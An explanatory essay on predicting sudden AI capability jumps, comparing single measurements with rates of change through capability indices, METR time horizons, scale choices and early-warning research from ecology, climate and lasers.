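# Predicting sudden AI capability jumps: single measurements compared with rates of change

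## What snapshots, trends and sudden jumps are

Predicting jumps in AI capability means working out in advance when AI systems will improve, or become more dangerous, faster than their recent history suggests. Forecasters and safety teams have two basic kinds of evidence. A snapshot is a measurement of some quantity at one time, such as a model's score on a test this month. A trend is the rate at which the quantity changes, which takes at least two measurements to estimate. The quantity may be a capability, such as skill at programming, or a condition in the world that makes harm from AI more likely.

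In a made-up example, a safety team sets a danger line at 60 on a capability index, and two developers each release a model that scores 40. The slow developer's models have been gaining 5 points a year and the fast developer's 20. The snapshot shows both 20 points short of the line, but if the rates hold, the fast developer will reach it in one year and the slow one in four. A team that planned its safeguards by the score alone would allow the same amount of time for both.

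Suppose another developer's newest model also scores 40 after years of gaining 5 points a year, but its next release scores 65. Neither the level nor the slope would have predicted this jump. The slow developer had the same level and stayed well below the line, and the slope implied a crossing four years away. Predicting the jump would have required a precursor, meaning some other measurable quantity that changes before the capability of interest does.

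### Steps, bends and crossings

The value at one time is the level, the rate of change is the slope, and an increase in the slope is an acceleration. A simple equation holds the two main ways in which a steady series can break at some date τ:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + s\cdot\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau] + c\cdot\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the slope before the break. The bracketed term is 0 before τ and 1 from then on, so *s* is the size of a one-off step and *c* is the change in slope.

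A level break is a sudden step, after which the old slope may resume. The move from 40 to 65 is a level break if later models go back to gaining 5 points a year. A slope break is a lasting change of slope. If the slow developer found a better training method and began to gain 20 points a year instead of 5, its slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) would be 4.

A 25-point step puts a developer with a slope of 5 points a year five years ahead of its old path, where it stays. A slope break from 5 to 20 points a year has a smaller effect at first, but it adds 15 points a year over the old path, so it overtakes the step after twenty months and its lead keeps growing.

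A threshold crossing is the moment when a quantity passes a value at which consequences change. It doesn't require a break in the trend. The fast developer crosses 60 on a straight line, but people who notice only the consequences may well call that a jump.

Researchers look for jumps along three different horizontal axes: calendar time, model size and training steps. Safety teams care about calendar time. Model size is the number of adjustable parameters in a model or, more loosely, the computing power used to train it. Training steps are the small updates by which a single model learns. An emergent capability is an ability that is near chance in smaller or less-trained models and appears abruptly in larger or longer-trained ones, so it is a jump along size or training steps. It need not be a jump in calendar time, and a jump in calendar time need not be a jump along either of the other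 axes. For example, if a developer goes straight from a small model to a very large one and nobody builds the models in between, an ability that grows smoothly with size will still jump in calendar time.

### From test scores to a capability index

Researchers can't observe capability directly, so they measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Very weak and extremely weak models both score 0% (or 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options), and good and superb models both score close to 100%. The score tracks capability only between these extremes. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow range, while questions of varied difficulty widen the range but make the result noisier at each point.

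A benchmark can therefore produce a jump out of steady progress. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

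where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's own slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A developer gaining a steady 10 points a year would need about three and a half years to do this on WeirdML and about sixteen months on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI could easily mistake that steady progress for a sudden jump.

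A single joint fit estimates all the unknowns. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version of the index gives each model a 90% credible interval and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit does not use release dates, so the roughly linear rise in capability over time is not built into the method.

However, the ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI warns that neither an ECI value nor an absolute slope means anything by itself, though a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. A danger threshold at some ECI value would therefore have to be based on what models at that value can do.

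The larger worry is the assumption that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false but adopt it for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The assumption fits even less well when humans are placed on the same scale. Most humans do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single axis with four. If a model improves suddenly in one dangerous skill and nowhere else, a single index may hardly move, so anyone relying on it to detect jumps could miss this one.

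Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI. It is based largely on unpublished benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones. They also show how hard it is to tell a step from a bend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, plotted Anthropic's models on the AECI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found a good fit with a step when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a step alone, but dprkay combines a step with a steeper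 slope, and 1.63 is within METR's interval. A short series of scores can fit both METR's account and dprkay's.

### The time horizon

METR's own measure uses a unit that people can picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

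$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, *t* is the task's length in human time and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, and *h* is the time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, one of 110 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long it can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

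Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust that slope more than any single model's horizon. If the sample of tasks is easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which on a logarithmic scale raises the whole line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

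The slope can still be wrong if the measurement error grows or shrinks along the series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though progress had not sped up. The new tasks mostly lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

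Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same steady progress is a straight line in ECI points and an ever steeper curve in hours. Equal multiples of the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves a little in the 2-to-30-minute range will therefore seem to make a sudden jump.

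The time horizon has a ceiling too, since a suite with few very long tasks cannot distinguish between the strongest models. METR called measurements above 16 hours on its 228-task suite unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer and more open-ended tasks for their November update. One task required models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because that result is at the bottom of the scale, it doesn't show how close the models were to success.

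### Risk factors

A jump may also occur in a risk factor, a measurable condition that makes serious harm from AI more likely. One example is how much AI speeds up AI research. Faster research produces more capable systems, which may speed up research again, and it leaves less time to make those systems safe. Anthropic has set a threshold for this speedup, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that capabilities advance, or that Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that the automation of research by AI, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

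This danger line is set on how fast capability changes, so the level of the risk factor is capability's rate of change. Even a snapshot of the risk factor therefore requires a trend in capability. Whether a measurement counts as a snapshot or a trend depends on which quantity it describes.

### Scoring a warning

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the event it predicts. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which the method raises an alarm. A more sensitive trigger usually gives more lead time but also more false alarms. Ho and colleagues tried a slope-based detector on simulated data with no acceleration in it, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose that real accelerations occur in one period out of ten and that the detector catches them all. In a hundred periods it would give 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer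 than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

Forecasts given as ranges should be tested for calibration, meaning that 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) recounts Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval (20th to 80th percentile) ran from about 15 to about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low. A single miss would prove little about her calibration, because well-calibrated 60% intervals should miss about 40% of the time. Imprecise measurement is a bigger obstacle. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider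 than Cotra's forecast range, so nobody can judge such a forecast right or wrong with much confidence.

Statisticians also grade methods by ranking. They take one case with an event and one without, and check how often the method gives the higher score to the case with the event. A method can rank every pair correctly and still be useless as a warning. Suppose a rule raises an alarm whenever a single release gains more than 15 points. In the made-up example, it flags the step from 40 to 65 but not the slow developer. It doesn't flag the fast developer either, as long as that developer's 20 points a year are spread over several releases. The rule then ranks the cases perfectly, but its alarm goes off only on the day of the release. Such a signal is called a nowcast because it detects an event as it happens, with almost no lead time.

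Whether a signal is a nowcast depends on which event people want to know about. In the simulations of Ho and colleagues, the detector found a doubling of the slope two to three months after it began, which is too late to predict the acceleration itself. But the same alarm can still warn of a later event. If the slow developer, at 40, speeds up to 20 points a year and an alarm follows three months later, the score is then 45 and will take another nine months to reach the line at 60.

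## What each method assumes, and when each predicts better

A single measurement can serve as a forecast only with a rule for acting on it, usually that the team acts once the score passes a fixed value. Under a trend rule, the team projects the recent slope forward and acts if the projected score reaches the dangerous level before safeguards could be ready. The two rules rest on different assumptions, so each can fail in cases where the other works.

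### What a snapshot rule needs

A snapshot rule needs a valid measure, one whose score tracks the harmful ability all the way up to the danger threshold. METR's time horizon, for example, can't support an alarm at 40 hours, because METR's longest task took 30 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Claude Mythos at roughly 40 hours, based on Anthropic's index.

The test must also bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Results depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a larger "scaffolding overhang" on very large tasks than its author had expected, and predicts significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements. A team that tests with an ordinary scaffold will then underestimate the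 model, and somebody else may get the same model past the danger threshold with a better scaffold.

Next, the team has to know how a model's score relates to danger. A threshold of 60 is useful only if models that score 60 can do the harmful task and models that score well below 60 can't.

Finally, the alarm must go off far enough below the line to cover the time until the next test and the time it takes to respond:

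$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; b_{\max}\,(\Delta + r) + \text{allowance for error}$$

Here *b*<sub>max</sub> is the fastest plausible slope, Δ the time between tests and *r* the time needed to put safeguards in place. The two made-up developers both score 40, and the danger line is 60. If tests come every six months and safeguards take three months, the developer gaining 20 points a year needs a margin of 15 points, so the alarm should be set at 45. The developer gaining 5 points a year needs a margin of less than 4, so its alarm should be set at about 56. A team that uses 45 for both will raise the alarm on the slow developer more than two years too early. The margin in a snapshot rule therefore depends on an assumption about the trend, but it requires only an upper limit on the slope, which is less than a trend rule requires.

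### What a trend rule needs

A trend rule needs a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing, which is difficult to construct and is discussed in its own section below. It also needs comparable measurements. A constant bias cancels out of a slope, but a change of scaffold halfway through the series can look like faster progress, as can a change in how often developers release models. If a series carries each record score forward until the next release, the measured frontier stays flat during long gaps and updates sooner once releases become frequent. To avoid this effect, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tried drawing straight lines between record-setting releases.

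The series must also be long enough, since two measurements give a slope but it takes at least three to see whether the slope is changing. Even with many measurements, forecasters have to decide where the relevant trend begins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two doubling times for the horizon on the same METR suite, 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the faster one by 6.9. The paper uses the faster rate because it covers the period in which people have applied frontier systems to research, which is a judgement about causes that can't be made from the curve alone.

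The last assumption is that whatever drove the trend will keep working as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the time horizon and the computing power used for training both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halved, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 196 days to 392, and forecasters could not have predicted the change from the earlier scores.

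Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the dependence on new inventions explicit. They treat capability as a product of several technologies, each of which follows an S-curve:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

While all *k* technologies are young, the product grows roughly like *e*<sup>*kx*</sup>. Each technology that levels off lowers the growth rate by one, and once all of them have leveled off, the product hardly grows. In this model, exponential growth lasts only as long as new technologies replace the old ones. The paper's example of a new technology is reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

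A new driver of progress can also make a trend's predictions too low. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underpredicted the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. They chose that date as a hard case.

### When a slope is worth its noise

Suppose the true score rises in a straight line by *b* points a year. A team measures it twice, *T* years apart, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation *s*. The team wants to predict the true score *h* years after the second measurement.

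The "no change" forecast simply repeats the second measurement. It misses all the growth, *bh*, and inherits that measurement's error, so its mean squared error is

$$s^2 + b^2h^2$$

Extrapolation adds *h* times the measured slope. On average it gets the growth right, but both measurement errors enter the slope, and the second one counts again through the starting point. Its mean squared error is

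$$s^2\left[\left(1+\frac{h}{T}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{h}{T}\right)^2\right] = s^2\left(1 + \frac{2h}{T} + \frac{2h^2}{T^2}\right)$$

Extrapolation wins when the second expression is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

$$b^2 > 2s^2\left(\frac{1}{hT} + \frac{1}{T^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose the slope is 15 points a year, the measurement error is 2 points and the forecast is for half a year ahead. If the measurements are half a year apart, the left side is 225 and the right side is 64, so the trend predicts better. Its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 4.5 points, compared with 7.8 for the snapshot. If the measurements are only 0.1 years (about five weeks) apart, the right side rises to 960 and the snapshot predicts better, with a typical error of 7.8 points compared with 15.6 for the trend. The two methods are equally accurate when the measurements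 are about twelve weeks apart.

Multiplying both sides by *T*² makes the condition easier to read:

$$(bT)^2 > 2s^2\left(1 + \frac{T}{h}\right)$$

The rate of change predicts better only when the real gain between the two measurements, *bT*, is large enough relative to the error in measuring that gain, which has variance 2*s*². If the forecast covers a period as long as the time between the measurements, the gain must exceed 2*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the error in a single measurement.

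Measuring over a longer span reduces the error in the slope more than testing more often does. Compared with two measurements, ten evenly spaced over the same span halve the variance of the slope, while two over double the span cut it to a quarter. But a longer span is also more likely to include a period when progress ran at a different rate.

The derivation assumes that the line stays straight, though the slope need not hold exactly. Ignoring noise, if the slope changes from *b* to *b′* right after the last measurement, extrapolation misses by |*b′* − *b*|*h* and "no change" misses by *b′h*. Extrapolation is therefore closer as long as progress continues at more than half its old rate. It is also closer whenever progress accelerates or steps upward, but it may still miss by a lot. Six months before the made-up jump from 40 to 65, it would have given 42.5.

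### The scale problem

A rescaling is monotone if it keeps every score in the same order. After any such rescaling, a snapshot rule raises the alarm on the same day as before, provided the team converts its danger threshold to the new units.

Slopes are less robust. Suppose a score *y* rises in a straight line with slope *b*, and somebody publishes *z* = *g*(*y*) instead. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g'(y)\,b, \qquad \frac{d^2z}{dt^2} = g''(y)\,b^2$$

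The new series accelerates where *g* curves upward and slows where it curves downward, even though the models are the same. For example, with a doubling time of 196 days, the logarithm of the time horizon rises by the same amount every year, but the horizon itself grows by more each year. A horizon that starts at 1 hour reaches 3.6 hours after one year, 13 after two and 48 after three, so the yearly gains are about 3, 10 and 35 hours.

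Some writers read those hours as amounts of capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling every seven months to mean that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the frontier gained a steady 0.55 units a year, which their formula converts to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in time horizon. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, so "three times as capable" has no meaning in its units.

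*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) shows that treating capability as proportional to time horizon has odd implications. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On that assumption, this single update was a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings of the horizon, it was about a tenth of the advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

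The choice of scale can also reverse a forecast. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so each doubling counted equally. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the raw horizons of 15 leading models, so an error of an hour counted the same for every model and the few newest ones dominated the fit. Their curve passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best model then, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling would be around four hours. The exponential has held up much better, as METR's interval for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, begins at 5.3 hours. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and didn't offer the curve as a rigorous forecast of their own.

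Taking logarithms doesn't fully solve the problem. *CurveShift* (2026) uses the logarithm of human time as its scale of difficulty because of a finding that difficulty rises linearly with it. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, add that there may be more flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in METR's suite. Todd reports an argument that would fit a flat stretch, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. In that case, the horizon would rise sharply after a small gain in skill.

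Lewis claims more broadly that capability has no natural unit. One of his examples is the spacing of ECI scores, which comes from the S-curve that the index's designers assumed for every benchmark. In another, a worker named Alice is 10% more productive than a worker named Bob. A recruiter who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her little more often than Bob. A scale built from wins and losses would put the same two workers far apart with the first recruiter and close together with the second.

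One reply to Lewis's post was that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. Nguyen and Fithian have evidence for something similar. They estimated each AI's ability on a scale where equal steps change the odds of success by equal factors, and after a linear rescaling these abilities almost coincided with METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996). This makes the logarithm a less arbitrary choice, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because the odds of success on METR's tasks are still not a measure of general capability.

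Another reader questioned his comparison with temperature, which Lewis presents as something scientists eventually learned to measure properly. Even in kelvins, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers cope by choosing an outcome they care about and looking for measurements that predict it. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad because money has a unit that people care about. Economic trends can still be unsafe to extrapolate, however. One commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue, extrapolated, would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

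Lewis concedes that intuition can rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the power of 250. Forecasters predicting when AI will cross a threshold can do better than intuition by testing candidate scales on data left out of the fit. They only need a scale on which past progress has been regular, which doesn't have to be the true unit of capability.

Some claims about acceleration also hold after rescaling. At a sudden slope break, the factor *g′*(*y*) is the same just before and just after the break, so it cancels out of the slope ratio. A sharp doubling of the slope is therefore a doubling on every smooth scale, if analysts measure close to the break. The ratio can depend on the scale when the acceleration is gradual, or when the scale itself has a kink at the break. Lewis suspects that such a kink occurred in 2024, when reasoning models and benchmarks suited to them appeared at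 about the same time.

### Which jumps each method can foresee

A trend can foresee a jump in consequences when the quantity underneath moves smoothly. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the AI must get every one right, and its error rate per step halves every six months, starting at 4%. Its chance of finishing the job goes from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over two years. Someone who draws a straight line through the first two success rates will expect the AI to reach 50% about 25 months after the first test. Someone who follows the error rate per step will expect it after 15 months, which is correct. Both are using a trend, but only one has chosen the quantity that changes regularly. (A strict scoring rule can create the same steep curve on a benchmark even where nothing of practical importance has changed.)

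Smooth progress need not have sudden consequences, however. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a win. Going from 10% to 90% against the same opponent takes about 760 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress. At, say, 50 points a year, a program would need fifteen years to go from nearly always losing to nearly always winning. Crossing the whole range of human players took even longer. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, machines entered that range by 1957 at the latest, and the top machine rating passed the top human one in 2006. How sudden the change is depends on how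 fast the rating rises relative to the 760 points.

General AI may move through the human range faster than chess programs did. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* roughly estimates that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while doubling the size of a human brain might add 300. It also argues that many narrow skills, each passing the human level gradually and at its own time, would probably not produce a much more rapid change overall. That is plausible for average performance, but a harmful act that requires several skills together becomes possible only when the last one arrives, and the others may be far advanced by then. A trend in average skill would not show when that happens, so a safety team would have to track the skill that is furthest behind.

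Past scores contain no sign of a jump caused by a new technique. Someone who knows about the cause might still foresee the jump, for example by hearing that a developer has had striking results with a new way of training models.

Sometimes a jump follows a hidden build-up. Suppose a developer's internal models gain a steady 20 points a year, but the company releases one only every eighteen months. The public sees no change and then a step of 30 points, while the company's staff see a straight line. Testing the public models more often wouldn't help an outsider predict the step, but measuring the newest internal model once would. Similarly, some ecosystems recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse, and some neural networks develop internal structure before their test scores change. In all these cases, measuring the quantity that is building up matters more than the choice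 between a single measurement and a rate of change.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Both methods start from what AI can already do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this is the wrong starting point for tasks that AI cannot do at all. A test on which every model scores zero also has a slope of zero, so a straight line through the results predicts that future models will score zero too. He would instead estimate how hard a task is and what resources it would take to automate it.

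Part of Erdil's case is historical. In 2013, economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify step by step, and deep learning proved them wrong. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to produce text and images. A table that Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do leaves out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil makes a similar criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. One of Acemoglu's sources estimated that about 20% of tasks were within reach of language models. Another estimated that 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision were worth automating. Acemoglu applied that 23% to the language-model tasks and assumed cost savings of about 15% on each. Erdil considers this method reasonable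 for slightly better language models, but not for systems that will do things today's cannot.

His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He lists four things that should be enough to match it on any cognitive task:

- about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second to run the system;
- about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it, roughly what a brain performs in thirty years;
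- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations of search.

By 2025 developers had all of these for most tasks except the algorithm. Erdil estimates that humanity had spent between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations and would multiply that total by about 1,000 by 2030. He spreads his uncertainty evenly over the 15 remaining powers of ten, from 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>. The increase by 2030 would cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

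Ho and colleagues provide independent support for his worry about scores near zero. They suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model does well on them yet. If so, a forecast based on those estimates would predict success later than it happens.

The historical examples are weaker evidence against extrapolating trends than they look. Frey and Osborne, the prediction-machine writers and Ng's table all described what AI could do at the time, so their failures count mainly against snapshots. Only one of Erdil's examples projects a rate of progress. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come in twenty years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. That rate came from the experts' impressions rather than a series of measurements. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for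 tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, which is where the ECI and the time horizon apply.

His result also depends on the choice of scale. Spreading the uncertainty evenly over powers of ten gives 20%, while spreading it evenly over the number of operations gives about one in a trillion. Powers of ten are the more sensible choice, because the alternative puts nine-tenths of the probability in the last power of ten, but the data don't require it. The thousandfold growth in computing is itself an extrapolated trend. Even if the 10% is right, it applies to human-level AI as a whole over about five years. A safety team could use it to justify preparing early, but would still need a precursor or a measured trend to know which year or release to worry about.

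## Evidence from ecosystems, climate and medicine

Ecologists, climate scientists and doctors have records of far more sudden changes than AI forecasters do, such as lakes turning murky, glacial periods ending and hospital patients collapsing. These records include enough cases for researchers to check warning methods against what happened next. Ecologists and climate scientists mostly look for warning signs in how a system fluctuates. Doctors can compare single measurements with rates of change more directly, by scoring the same patients on a risk factor's current value and on how fast it is changing.

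### Critical slowing down

A shallow lake can stay clear for years while nutrients run into it, then turn murky after a small further increase. Cleaning it up may require cutting the nutrients to well below the level at which it turned. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p - x^2$$

where *x* is the state of the lake and *p* falls as outside conditions get worse. As long as *p* is positive, the lake has a stable resting point at √*p* and a point of no return at −√*p*. After a small disturbance it goes back to the resting point, but below −√*p* it runs away towards some other state. The two points move together as *p* falls, and at *p* = 0 they meet and vanish. That is the tipping point.

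Close to the resting point, disturbances shrink at the rate *r* = 2√*p*, which in this model is also the distance between the resting point and the point of no return. The recovery rate therefore measures how close the lake is to tipping. Working this out from the lake's level requires knowing where the point of no return is. Theorists call the fall of *r* towards zero "critical slowing down".

Few people can disturb a lake on purpose and time its recovery, so researchers let the weather do it. If random shocks of strength σ keep hitting a system that recovers at rate *r*, then

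$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2r}, \qquad \text{lag-1 autocorrelation} = e^{-r\,\Delta t}$$

where Δ*t* is the time between measurements and the lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. When recovery is slow, shocks pile up, which raises the variance. Each shock also remains visible for longer, so neighbouring measurements look more alike. Suppose *r* falls from 1 to 0.25 and measurements are one time unit apart. The variance quadruples, from 0.5σ² to 2σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

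The average may hardly move in the meantime, so extrapolating it would lead somebody to expect no change even when the fluctuations show a strong trend. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed monitoring both statistics as early warnings for many kinds of system.

The effect occurs in at least one well-controlled system, a laser, which begins to emit light when its pump power passes a threshold. (This transition is gentler than the lake's, because in theory the light grows smoothly from zero.) In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) disturbed a laser with microsecond kicks and timed its responses, averaging over many kicks because single responses varied a lot. With short kicks, the response lasted longest at the threshold. Longer kicks also gave advance warning, because the response lengthened before the pump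 power reached the threshold and lasted longest at 98% of it.

These results are all for fixed pump powers. When Marconi and colleagues raised the power steadily, the response was slowest only after the threshold, too late to serve as a warning, and faster ramps pushed this peak further past it. Their formula predicted a peak 1.6% past the threshold on the slowest of three ramps and 6.4% past it on the fastest, in partial agreement with the measurements.

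### How often the signals fail

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have one short series and no way to repeat it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined how much researchers can learn from such a series. They used a simulated population under growing pressure, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters were pushing towards collapse, and an Antarctic ice-core record. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. Then they simulated 500 series from each model and checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two sets. They also directly compared how probable the data were under each model.

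With the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of stable series, the two methods caught these shares of the approaching collapses:

| Series | Measurements | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Random alarms would also catch 5%. To catch 90% of collapses by their rising variance, a monitor would have to accept false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable series respectively. These conditions favour the signal, because the simulated systems follow the equations it comes from. The same is true of the model comparison, so its perfect score on the ice core probably overstates its accuracy.

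Testing warning signals on past collapses can also make a useless signal look reliable. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions that could collapse only by chance. They selected 266 that collapsed and examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these than in otherwise identical populations that survived, although no tipping point was approaching.

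A stable population is always being pulled back towards its resting point, so it can cross the boundary by chance only if it gets there quickly, through a string of steps in the same direction. Those steps resemble each other and lie far from the average, so they raise both statistics at the end of the record. A researcher who studies only famous collapses will count these cases as successful predictions. The prosecutor's fallacy in the title is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The remedy is to include systems that didn't collapse, or to run experiments with replicates.

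In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They chose the data processing that favoured the signals. The best approach, which pooled several series from each lake, was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, but both 95% intervals included 50%. Most of the other approaches did no better than chance.

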